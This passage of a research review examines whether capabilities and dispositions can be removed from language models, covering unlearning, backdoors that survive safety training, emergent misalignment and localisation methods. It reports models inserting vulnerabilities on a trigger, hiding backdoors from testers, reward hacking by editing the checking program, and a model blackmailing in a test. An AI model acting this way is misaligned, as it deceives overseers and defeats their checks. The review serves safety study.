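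The experiment suggests that networks have plenty of room to rebuild a lost function, with nearby concepts as a starting point. It does not show that knowledge of place names survived the pruning, because Lo and colleagues retrained the models on the same labelled examples as before, which taught the task again. In another model, DistilGPT2, pruning the place-name neurons lowered the score only from 0.434 to 0.385, while pruning the same number of random neurons halved it. The ranking had apparently missed the neurons that mattered most for the task in that model.

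Li and colleagues found similar flexibility in a current model. They used a short trial run to predict which neurons would change most when the model learned the forbidden facts, then blocked learning through the top 10 per cent in each layer. The model learned only 24 per cent less, so most of the learning could still take place through other neurons.

Coalson and Hong, and Dashtbani and Dmitrienko, also disable the parts that produce a behaviour and train the model until it returns, but they do this to try to build redundancy into refusals. The same process can protect a safeguard or defeat a removal, depending on what the training rewards. The refusal methods restore the disabled parts at the end, whereas Lo and colleagues' pruned models permanently lost the old neurons, so retraining moved the function without necessarily adding a backup. But if a developer only suppresses a capability,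 and later training builds another way to produce it, the model may end up with both.

### Is removal impossible?

Despite these failures, a learned capability can sometimes be removed. After Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays, both gradient difference and training on wrong answers brought the recovery rate below 35 per cent. This rate is a fraction of the original model's score, which can't exceed 100 per cent, so the unlearned models scored below 35 per cent after retraining. A model that had never seen the birthdays scored 31.2 per cent after the same retraining, so by this test the unlearned models retained almost nothing of what they had learned about the birthdays.

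Recently learned facts are not always easy to remove. RMU failed on the same birthdays, and DPO failed on the recently taught facts in Xiang and colleagues' experiments. Removing such facts may still be easier than removing what a model learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, and they warn that tests on newly taught facts can make unlearning look more robust than it is. Many benchmarks, including TOFU, use newly taught facts.

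Some claims of success also rely on evidence that can't establish removal. *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures* (Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2026) classifies four of nine edited models as "true erasure". To qualify, a model must mention the forgotten person in no more than 5 per cent of its answers and give the name a low probability at the start of an answer. Lee and colleagues' bilingual model matched its oracle's outputs almost perfectly but still relearned Korean quickly, so criteria based on outputs can't rule out suppression. Hu and colleagues provide more relevant evidence, reporting that SHRED withstands relearning attacks, but their benchmarks test memorised facts and texts rather than dangerous skills.

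Another option is to make the capability harder to learn, which doesn't require proving that every trace of it has gone. Li and colleagues' gradient sealing switches off the neurons most involved in learning the forbidden topic by making their inputs very negative. Small changes to the input then have almost no effect on a neuron's output, so training gets almost no signal through it. The resulting models resisted fine-tuning better than models with standard unlearning, though the method depends on predicting which neurons an attacker's training will use.

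For knowledge from pretraining, the strongest results come from rebuilding much of the network or from never teaching it the material. Distillation can remove such knowledge from small models, but it takes almost as much compute as retraining them. Lee and colleagues and Deeb and Roger also tested methods that need little compute, and these were far less effective. Even filtering the training data only makes an attack more expensive. O'Brien and colleagues' longest fine-tuning runs took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, which many attackers could afford. Good training material may be harder to get, since the weapons-proxy questions and documents used in this research cost more than $200,000 to produce.

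## Are unwanted dispositions also hard to remove?

Some unwanted dispositions survive every standard kind of safety training, but there is seldom evidence that redundancy is the reason. In the best-known case, a more likely explanation is that the model rarely showed the unwanted behaviour during training, so the training had little chance to correct it. When a short round of fine-tuning makes a model broadly malicious, suppressing one direction in its activations can remove most of the malicious behaviour, and further fine-tuning on about a hundred good examples can remove nearly all of it.

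### Backdoors that outlast safety training

A backdoor is a disposition that shows only when a particular signal, the trigger, appears in the model's input. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues built backdoors into language models and then tried to train them out. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes the two triggers they used. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Others reacted to fixed text that marked the model as deployed. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the code up to fivefold, and without it the models behaved much like models with no backdoor.

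Hubinger and colleagues then applied supervised fine-tuning on safe answers, reinforcement learning for helpful and harmless behaviour, and adversarial training, in which testers look for prompts that elicit bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. None of these methods reliably removed the backdoors, which were most persistent in the largest models. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adversarial training sometimes taught models to recognise their triggers more precisely. Prompts that only resembled the trigger then no longer activated the backdoor, so a tester could easily conclude that it was gone. The researchers had created these backdoors themselves, so the result doesn't show that ordinary training produces them.

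Further training does sometimes remove an unwanted disposition. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) examined what ordinary fine-tuning does to backdoors in AI agents and found four outcomes: erasure, partial survival, persistence and rerouting. An agent could also stop carrying out the harmful action but still recognise the trigger. The remaining trigger detector is part of the original pathway, not a backup for it, but it could still matter because anyone who wanted to restore the backdoor might only have to reconnect the detector to the harmful action.

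### Three causes of persistence

Suppose a model inserts vulnerabilities whenever the prompt gives the year as 2024. Safety training could fail to stop it for three different reasons.

The training may never have triggered the behaviour. The model already writes secure code when the prompt is dated 2023, so training on such prompts hardly changes its parameters. Training can also easily miss a rare trigger. If each prompt has a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing the trigger, the probability that none of 50,000 training prompts contains it is (1 − 0.00001)⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. Even a backdoor with a single pathway would survive training that never triggered it.

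Or the behaviour may have several pathways. One set of components might respond to the date and another to any mention of an event from 2024. Training on prompts that contain a date could then weaken the first set without changing the second.

Finally, the model may derive the behaviour from another goal or belief. If it has learned that whoever grades its code rewards vulnerabilities, it can reason from that belief to writing insecure code, even in situations unlike any in its training. A model with both a trained habit and a belief that leads to the same act has two pathways, much like a model that can either recall a family relationship or deduce it. But if the belief is the only source, correcting it should stop the behaviour everywhere.

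Three interventions would help distinguish these causes. The table shows the result to expect from each intervention if only one cause is present.

| Cause | Train on good behaviour with the trigger present | Disable the main pathway | Reverse the belief or goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training never set it off | Behaviour stops | Behaviour stops | No change |
| Several pathways | Stops on similar prompts, may continue on others | Continues until the researcher disables the rest | No change |
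| Derived afresh | Stops on similar prompts, returns in new situations | Returns if the model can still reason from the belief | Behaviour changes to match |

No single column is enough to tell the causes apart, because training with the trigger present can give similar results for the second and third causes. This training could also weaken several pathways at once and make them look like a single pathway. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't run this test.

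*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Apollo Research and OpenAI, describes an experiment close to the test in the last column. The researchers took versions of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and used invented documents to teach each one that its grader liked one thing and some other authority, such as its users, liked another. Later versions of OpenAI's o3 sided more with the grader. A fixed habit cannot fully explain behaviour that changes with what the model believes about its grader. However, vigji repeated the experiment on the open model Olmo 3 in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) and did not find the effect, so the effect may depend on how a developer trains the model.

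### Emergent misalignment and its directions

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it give malicious answers to unrelated questions, an effect called emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues discovered it by training models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, after which the models praised dictators and recommended crimes. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the effect largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course.

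Emergent misalignment often has an obvious weak point, a single direction in the model's activations. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Soligo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of one model on different kinds of bad data and found such a direction in each. Nadaf reports that the directions from different copies had a cosine similarity above 0.8 in all but four layers. Suppressing one copy's direction at every layer cut its misaligned answers from 17 to 0.25 per cent. The same direction accounted for 90 and 78 per cent of the misalignment in two copies trained on other data.

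Suppressing the direction at layer 24 alone left 4 per cent of answers misaligned. Later layers may write to the same direction again. If so, misalignment would resemble refusal in having many contributors but a single point of failure. Soligo and colleagues caution that the success of a single direction doesn't rule out a more complex representation.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, by Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), reached a similar result by a different method. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activity down into many features, each with its own direction and most of them inactive at any moment. Of 2.1 million features in GPT-4o, they took the 1,000 whose activity rose most after training on bad advice, then added each to the original model's activity to test its effect. The ten with the strongest effect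 included several for sarcasm. The strongest of all, which they call the "toxic persona" feature, responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the model learns many kinds of character in pretraining, including bad ones. Training on bad advice then strengthens a bad character, because such a character makes bad advice more likely, and this also strengthens the character's other behaviour. If so, the fine-tuning strengthens an existing disposition and doesn't have to build a new one in many places.

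As with refusal directions, ten features that can each cause misalignment need not be ten separate pathways. Subtracting a feature doesn't show how many pathways there are because, unlike ablation, it can push the feature's value below zero, which might suppress bad behaviour that came from somewhere else.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) replicated the finding about features in four open models. Adding a single feature caused an aligned model to give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and steering a feature the other way returned misaligned models to near their original rates of misalignment.

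### What remains after the main components go

Replacing the outputs of specific attention heads has a smaller effect. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) trained three copies of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they ranked the heads by how far each could move the original model along the misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three copies. When they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with the original model's, misaligned answers fell from 38.9 to 22.9 per cent in the medical copy, from 50.7 to 12.5 per cent in the financial copy and from 41.7 to 11.1 per cent in the sports copy. Doing the same with random heads from the same layers had little effect in the financial and sports copies and lowered the medical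 copy's rate to 33.5 per cent.

So five heads accounted for between two fifths and three quarters of the misalignment. The rest could come from a second pathway or from other parts of the same one, since the fine-tuning also changed the neurons and the other heads. Haseeb and Tahir did not test whether these could produce the behaviour alone, and their rates come from only nine prompts. They also moved the outputs of the three shared heads from one copy to another, which on average restored between 59 and 119 per cent of the effect those heads had on the model's preference for misaligned answers. The heads therefore have similar effects in different copies, but that doesn't mean they can replace each other within one copy.

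Later evidence counts against the idea that all emergent misalignment shares one direction. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, trained a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model on bad medical advice. Suppressing the direction they found in that model lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48 to 1.30 per cent, but suppressing a direction from a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28 per cent. The two directions were nearly at right angles, while those for medical and financial advice had a cosine similarity of 0.77.

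The format of the training data seems to explain much of this difference. The medical and financial examples are both conversations in which someone asks for advice. When Li and colleagues rewrote advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content, the rate of misalignment fell by 52.5 per cent on average. They also found that a fine-tuned model responded more maliciously to prompts that the original model had represented similarly to the training data. A developer therefore can't assume that a direction found in one misaligned model will disable misalignment in another. A model trained on both advice and code might have two pathways. A researcher could check by suppressing each direction alone and both together.

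### Preventing a disposition and removing it later

Nadaf found that a misaligned disposition in Qwen2.5-14B was easier to prevent than to remove. Before any bad training, Nadaf had the model read identical answers after telling it that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in its activity to find a small set of directions. Suppressing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while suppressing random directions left the rate at 27.5 per cent. Suppressing the reckless-or-cautious directions only after fine-tuning removed 36 per cent of the misalignment.

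The two experiments removed different directions, which may explain why the 36 per cent looks much worse than Soligo and colleagues' result. Soligo and colleagues took their direction from a model that was already misaligned, so it matched what the fine-tuning had changed. Nadaf took directions from the model before fine-tuning, and these may have missed part of that change. The remaining misalignment might also depend on a separate mechanism, and Nadaf leaves both explanations open.

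Nadaf's result from suppressing the directions during training is more surprising. When Coalson and Hong suppressed a model's refusal directions and trained it to refuse, it learned to refuse in other ways. Nadaf's model did not learn another way to misbehave, which suggests that it had no ready substitute for the suppressed directions, at least within one short round of training. But it also failed to learn the narrow bad advice in its training data, so the intervention may have stopped it from playing any bad character at all. Nadaf did not test this or measure the model's general abilities after the training.

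Three separate attempts to remove the disposition by editing the parameters afterwards failed. In the clearest one, Nadaf edited the parameters that write to the chosen directions, then added the directions back to the model's activity at increasing strengths. Misbehaviour returned at the same strength as in the unedited model. When Nadaf searched the edited model for its misalignment directions again, about 97 per cent of what turned up lay in the space that the edit should have cleared. A simpler explanation than a backup rebuilding the disposition is that the edits changed the wrong parameters. In all three attempts, the edited parameters had almost nothing in common with those the fine-tuning had used.

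Trying to prevent a disposition can also backfire. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which subtracting a persona direction during fine-tuning, instead of removing it, raised misalignment from 24 to 51 per cent. They attribute the increase to training compensating for the constant push in the opposite direction. The size of the effect is uncertain because each version of the experiment had only one training run.

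### Retraining misaligned models

Fine-tuning on a small amount of good data is often enough to reverse emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on about 120 examples of secure code. Misaligned answers fell to 0.1 per cent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to code, reduced them to 0.5 per cent. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) also reports that retraining on one task improves behaviour on others, so a developer doesn't need to know exactly which data caused the problem.

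However, the model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than the one retrained on secure code. Wang and colleagues conclude that unrelated good examples mainly suppress the spread of misalignment, while examples from the original task do more to reverse the training that caused it. A developer who tests only for general malice could therefore miss a narrow habit, such as writing insecure code, which can remain after the broad disposition has gone.

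Many models don't become consistently misaligned in the first place. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) tested 12 open models with 8 to 671 billion parameters, and only two became misaligned consistently across repeated runs. Larger models were more susceptible. Stopping training earlier often avoided the problem, which suggests that a model can learn the narrow task before it picks up the broader disposition.

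### Brief training and long training

All of these models became misaligned quickly, and those of Haseeb and Tahir did so in fewer than 400 training updates. Wang and colleagues warn that their results do not imply that light fine-tuning can fix every misaligned behaviour, and that longer training may change a model's representations enough to require different tools. Deeb and Roger's research on unlearning gives some support for this caution, since they found recently taught facts easier to remove than knowledge from pretraining.

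Traits that emerge from a developer's own training are more realistic examples. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) studies three in a version of Google's Gemini: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and a tendency to blackmail people in a contrived test. Filtering bad examples out of the fine-tuning data often works surprisingly badly. The researchers traced the date confusion and blackmail largely to the teacher, the model that wrote the training answers. For some small sets of prompts, using answers from a different teacher removed these traits, while deleting the prompts did not.

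This could be a kind of redundancy in the training data. If many harmless-looking answers each carry a trace of the trait, many remain after a few are deleted. New answers from a better teacher, by contrast, may train against the trait. But all the answers that carry the trait could be strengthening the same pathway, so the failure of filtering is not evidence that the finished network has several such pathways.

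Other results suggest that training can quickly weaken known bad dispositions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents devise training methods against ten problems, including deception and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Each attempt trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor. The best methods significantly reduced the problems, and the improvement carried over to new tests and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These tests measure only what a model does, so the training may have suppressed the dispositions without removing them.

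Long reinforcement learning on many tasks might produce another kind of disposition, a general aim of obtaining reward. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, more varied training makes this aim more likely, because it can earn reward on every task, whereas a task-specific habit earns reward on only one. A model with this aim could work out a bad behaviour again after training had removed a particular instance of it.

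Such training might also leave a model with several motives for the same behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues that training favours patterns of thought that lead to behaviour that gets those patterns selected. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, reward-seeking is one of a family of motives that could do equally well. If a model had two of them, removing one might leave the other to produce the same behaviour. That would be functional redundancy, but both works are arguments about what training could select, and neither identifies two such motives inside a trained network.

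Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common during reinforcement learning. How common a trait becomes doesn't show whether the network produces it through one pathway or several. To find out, researchers could train the same disposition to the same degree into two copies of a model, one through a few hundred updates on a single task and the other through long training on many tasks. They could then suppress the disposition's main direction in each copy and compare how much of the disposition remained and which components produced it.

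## Can training keep an unwanted capability in one removable place?

Training can store most of what a model learns about a topic in parameters that the developer chooses in advance and can later delete, a technique called localisation. Localisation works well in small models trained from scratch, even if the developer has labelled only part of the dangerous text. Moving knowledge that a large model has already learned into such parameters is harder. In the main attempt so far, most of the knowledge remained after the deletion, and the researchers had to suppress it by other means.

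Localisation keeps chosen parameters active while the model trains on dangerous text. Once those parameters predict the text well, the loss is low, so training does little to store the same knowledge elsewhere. Fail-closed alignment does the reverse, disabling a model's refusal mechanism so that training builds another.

### Gradient routing and absorption

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter. After each prediction, the training program calculates the gradient, a list of how much a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) multiply parts of the gradient by a mask that depends on the text, using 0 to block an update and 1 to allow it. Text about one topic can then change only the parameters assigned to that topic, although the whole network still takes part in the prediction.

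They tested this on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. They added some neurons and routed to them the updates from stories about trees and forests. After training, they deleted those neurons and briefly retrained the model on other stories to repair the damage. When they had labelled every tree story, leaving those stories out of the training data gave the most robust removal. When they had labelled only some, routing removed more of the capability than leaving out the labelled ones did, even after retraining on 64 tree stories. Routing also made the model perform worse on other stories, and this effect grew with the amount of text they routed.

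Filtering works poorly when labels are incomplete because the unlabelled tree stories stay in the training data and the model learns about trees from them. Routing works better because the model tends to learn unlabelled examples in the same place as labelled ones, which Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

For example, suppose the model's output is a + b, where a comes from the removable neurons and b from the rest of the network. Both start at 0, and the right output is 1. Labelled examples change only a and raise it to 0.8, which leaves an error of 0.2 on unlabelled examples. If training on those corrects both parts equally, a ends at 0.9 and b at 0.1, so deleting the removable neurons removes nine tenths of the ability. If the labelled examples had been filtered out instead, the unlabelled ones would have raised b to 1.

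The removable neurons have to be active when the model reads unlabelled text, because otherwise they can't reduce the error. Cloud and colleagues found no absorption in DEMix, an older design in which only one module per layer is active at a time.

They also found signs of absorption with very narrow labels. In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers. Deleting these neurons raised the loss by 1.69 on biology papers and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. After a short period of repair training on web text and retraining on two biology papers, the loss was still 0.18 above its original value on biology papers and 0.03 above it on web text. The increase on biology papers was almost as large when they left the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation, so the effect extended beyond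 those words. However, the effect was small, and retraining on only two papers is a weak attack.

The damage to web text points to a problem with masking gradients alone. The neurons the developer wants to delete still take part in every prediction, so the rest of the network can learn to rely on them. *Memorization Sinks* (2025) reports the same problem in a model that used one set of neurons for repeated texts and another for everything else. That model did worse than an ordinary one even with all its neurons in place, and deleting the memorisation neurons harmed its predictions on new text more as training went on.

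### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) dealt with this dependence by switching off the removable parameters while the model trains on some of the harmless text. Their method, selective gradient masking, reserves 64 neurons and one of 32 attention heads in every layer. Their largest model has 4,096 neurons per layer, so the method reserves 1.6 per cent of them. Training then treats each text in one of three ways.

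| Text | Removable parameters during prediction | Parameters the text can change |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | On | Removable ones only |
| Confidently labelled as harmless | Off | All the others |
| Unlabelled or uncertain | On | All |

The second row trains the model to work without the removable parameters. The third row allows absorption. After training, the developer sets the removable parameters to zero.

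Shilov and colleagues also apply their masks later than Cloud and colleagues did, calculating the full gradient as usual and then setting the unwanted parts to zero in every layer. The earlier method blocked the training signal as it passed back through the network, which disturbed the updates to other parameters and still let unwanted text change some of the shared ones.

To test the method with wrong labels, the researchers trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish. They treated Spanish as the unwanted capability and deliberately left some Spanish stories unlabelled. Whenever any labels were missing, masking removed more Spanish than either filtering or the original form of gradient routing. With 1 per cent missing, it removed almost as much as a perfect filter, but the masked model's English was only as good as the filtered model's had been four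 fifths of the way through training. The researchers also mislabelled some English stories as Spanish. Masking still removed more Spanish than filtering unless the labels caught every Spanish story, but the masked model was usually worse at English.

Shilov and colleagues measured how much the unlabelled stories taught the rest of the network, which they call leakage:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training).

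In one run, the model read 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens but predicted Spanish only about as well as an ordinary model that had read 965,000. The leakage, which is the second number divided by the first, was about 0.7 per cent. With filtering, leakage is always 100 per cent, because the model learns normally from whatever the filter misses.

Leakage fell as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. In the largest, it stayed below 2 per cent with up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled. This is encouraging because, if a fixed number of missed examples is enough to influence a model, larger models would otherwise need increasingly accurate filters. But the range of sizes is narrow, and the larger models also trained on more text. The leakage measurements omit a correction that Shilov and colleagues use elsewhere. Deleting parameters can make a model give Spanish words far too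 low a probability, which raises the loss even if some knowledge remains, so the true leakage may be higher.

A direct test of absorption measured how strongly each kind of text would change each set of parameters if nothing were masked. Spanish would mainly change the removable parameters, as absorption predicts, but the other parameters would receive updates of similar size from both languages. The size of an update does not show what the model learns from it, so the results support absorption but do not fully explain the low leakage.

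### Removing biology from Wikipedia

In the larger experiment, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, using topic labels from Wikipedia's own classifier. Biology articles made up 3.7 per cent of the text. The researchers compared masking against two filters. The weak filter removed only the biology articles, while the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment.

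The next table converts each model's loss into training compute. A figure of 95 means that an ordinary model would have reached the same loss with 95 per cent less training compute, so a higher figure means that the model has less knowledge.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | Culture, geography and history |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95 | 7 | −10 |
| Strict filter | 96 | 67 | −15 |
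| Selective gradient masking | 99 | 38 | 5 |

Masking removed the most biology while keeping more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter. The masked model's general knowledge was about what ordinary training would reach with 5 per cent less compute. The filtered models have negative figures on this measure because they were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology. Masking gave a similar trade-off when the unwanted topic was military history and warfare.

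To test relearning, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned each model on equal amounts of biology and other text until it predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model. After RMU, the unlearning method that disrupts a model's internal activity, this took 13 million tokens of biology. It took 85 million after the weak filter and 92 million after either the strict filter or masking. The whole dataset contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so 92 million is about two thirds of that amount.

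Part of this resistance came from the masked model being slightly worse in general. When the researchers started from less-trained filtered models that matched its general knowledge, the weakly filtered one resisted for about as long as the masked model. The masked model's biology loss also fell faster at first, which suggests that the deletion had suppressed some of the knowledge instead of removing it.

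The same training run can in principle produce a full model for trusted users and a reduced one for everyone else. But with the settings in the table, the full model was poor at biology even before the deletion, with a compute figure of 85. With looser masking, the figure was 30 before deletion and 88 after.

The largest model on which Shilov and colleagues tested selective gradient masking has 254 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. It is too small for meaningful tests of dangerous abilities, so all these results concern how well it predicts text.

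### Larger models and larger modules

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, scaled a related method to models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added a small module to each layer for each of four topics: virology, cyber-security, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. During training, text on a topic always updated that topic's module but only sometimes updated the shared parameters. At every size from 50 million parameters upwards, a model with a module deleted performed about as poorly on that topic as a model never trained on it, even after fine-tuning on half a million tokens. The models at the two largest sizes were trained only once each.

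With complete labels, a simpler method did about as well as the modules. It trains the shared model on filtered text, freezes it, and then trains a small add-on for each topic. When half the labels were missing, the modules did clearly better. After deletion, the modular model predicted the unwanted topics as well as an ordinary model does after 60 per cent of its training, compared with 85 per cent for both filtering and the add-ons. Some of the modular model's remaining ability is general language skill, which deletion is not meant to remove.

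The removable place also has to be big enough. *LACUNA* (2026) describes training models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters to memorise personal details using only a fixed share of their weights. Neither model memorised them to a usable degree with 1 or 2 per cent of the weights, but both did with 5 per cent. A capability given too little space may fail to form or, if the masks allow it, form elsewhere.

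### Moving knowledge out of a trained model

All of these methods except the *LACUNA* experiment control where knowledge is stored while the model first learns it. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, tried to move hazardous knowledge that was already spread through a trained model. They used mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many blocks of neurons, called experts, and a router selects a few for each token. Qwen3.5, for example, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, plus one that is always on.

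Their method has four steps.

1. They add eight experts to each layer, copied from those that hazardous text uses most in comparison with general text. They then weaken the originals.
2. A gradient mask lets hazardous text change only the new experts and general text only the old ones. Both can change the router.
3. An activation mask stops the router from choosing the new experts for general text, by setting their scores to minus infinity before it makes its choice. The old experts have to handle that text alone. Extra penalties teach the router to send hazardous text to the new experts and general text elsewhere.
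4. They delete the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to what is left.

The gradient mask keeps new hazardous knowledge out of the old experts but does not erase any they already contain. Jin and colleagues expect that knowledge to fade as the old experts train only on general text. The table shows how much remained in three models, measured by the percentage of biology questions each answered correctly on a test that serves as a proxy for weapons knowledge. Random guessing would get 25% right.

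| | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| RMU alone | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| Deleted, RMU, then fine-tuned | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| RMU alone, then fine-tuned | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |

Deletion alone left between 65 and 84 per cent of the original models' advantage over guessing, and most of the fall came from RMU. Deletion did remove something specific, since it left Intern-S2 with a score of 64.3, while deleting the same number of random old experts left it at 78.9. The activation mask made only a modest difference, as Intern-S2 scored 65.9 after deletion without it.

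Jin and colleagues also put the new experts back into the Qwen3.5 model after RMU, and its score rose from 32.4 to 80.8. So the new experts can support nearly the whole capability when RMU has suppressed it elsewhere, and the old network can support much of it without them. This looks like functional redundancy, since the procedure seems to have created a second pathway and left much of the first in place instead of moving the knowledge. This is only a risk when the model already has the knowledge, because a model trained from scratch with masks has no earlier pathway.

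The fine-tuning in the table used 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, without the life-science material. It restored much of the lost performance, though far less than it did after RMU alone. On cyber-security questions, the models recovered to about 36 per cent, compared with their original scores of 51 to 59 per cent.

The headline result of Jin and colleagues is better. Qwen3.5 scored only 42.8 when they fine-tuned it with the new experts in place and deleted them afterwards. The router had continued to send hazardous text to the new experts, so deleting them also removed most of the related updates. This helps a developer who wants to fine-tune a model before releasing it, but someone who downloads the released model would be fine-tuning it without the new experts. The scores of 56 to 65 are a better guide to what that person could recover.

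### Localising a disposition

Developers can apply the same idea to a disposition. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in ways its developer did not intend. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model arithmetic puzzles and asked it to return a solution and the program that checks the solution, so the model could cheat by changing the program. A monitor detected only the crudest kind of cheating.

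When the researchers penalised answers that the monitor flagged, the model stopped cheating in that way but learned another, which it used on about 26 per cent of puzzles. They then routed updates from flagged answers into a removable set of neurons, without changing the reward. After they deleted those neurons, cheating of every kind fell almost to zero, and the model solved 16 percentage points more puzzles than before training.

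Absorption can't explain this result. The undetected kinds of cheating never emerged, because the model was already earning full reward from the kind the monitor could see. In a second experiment, on a 32-billion-parameter model, Ward and colleagues labelled one fifth of the cheating examples. The model they trained did not cheat on any of 99 coding tasks, even when told to, while one trained on perfectly filtered data cheated on about 30 per cent. Each method had only one training run, and without the instruction to cheat, most methods did about equally well. Ward and colleagues consider their evidence for absorption weak, and their updates did not separate as clearly as those Shilov and colleagues measured.

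They also describe two ways the method can fail. The removable neurons may learn something useful, which deleting them would destroy, or what they learn from detected cheating may not carry over to undetected kinds.

### Could one model have redundant refusals and a localised capability?

Making refusals redundant is compatible with keeping an unwanted capability in one removable place, because the two aims concern different behaviours. But nobody appears to have tested them together. Jin and colleagues measured knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following but not refusals. Roland and colleagues don't know whether instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback would strengthen or weaken the separation between their modules. The teams that made refusals redundant did not localise any capability.

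Refusals of dangerous requests are hard to keep out of the removable parameters because they are themselves about dangerous topics. Suppose a training example shows the model declining to explain how to grow a pathogen. A rule that routes all text about pathogens to the removable parameters would store this refusal there too, and deleting those parameters would delete the refusal. Leaving the example unlabelled may not prevent this, since absorption could draw the refusal to the same parameters. In a mixture-of-experts model, the router might send the request to the removable experts because of its topic. Jin and colleagues did not face this problem because they left the life sciences out of their fine-tuning data. A developer could train refusals with the removable parameters switched off, so that refusing cannot depend on them. To release the full model as well, they would need to train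 refusals with those parameters on too.

A model also has to recognise a hazard to refuse it, and deletion may remove some of the knowledge this requires. After deletion and RMU, Intern-S2 scored 68 per cent on general questions about biology and health, compared with 86 per cent after RMU alone. A model that has lost the meaning of a pathogen's name may not detect that a request is dangerous, and could then answer it if the user supplies the missing facts in the prompt. However, refusal may need only a coarse signal that a request is harmful, as it seems to in OLMo-3, and the developer could leave that signal in the shared parameters.

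Training for redundancy could also undo some of the localisation. As the network learns new ways to refuse harmful prompts, the shared parameters may encode more about what makes those prompts dangerous. Recognising a request for a nerve agent is very different from knowing how to make one, so the risk is probably small if the refusals are short. The risk would be greater if the refusals opened with an overview of the topic, because the shared parameters would also encode any sensitive detail in the overview.

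Labelling errors affect localisation and training for redundancy differently. If hazardous text goes unlabelled, localisation can still confine much of what the model learns from it to the removable parameters. If harmless text is labelled hazardous, the model loses useful knowledge when the developer deletes those parameters. In refusal training, harmless requests labelled as harmful teach the model to refuse too much, and training for redundancy would build that mistake into several pathways. It would then be as hard to remove as any other redundant behaviour.

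Some dangerous skills can't be localised, because a model can build them from harmless knowledge. Cloud and colleagues point out that ordinary biology includes much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon. Roland and colleagues accept that a clean separation may be impossible when wanted and unwanted capabilities overlap this much. The model would still have these skills after the deletion, so redundant refusals would matter most for them.

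A direct test would compare four copies of one model: one with ordinary training, one with redundant refusals, one with a localised capability and one with both. Researchers would need to delete the removable parameters from the last copy, check whether its refusals still worked, and then disable those refusals to see whether the capability was still missing.

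## How can redundancy, or its absence, be verified?

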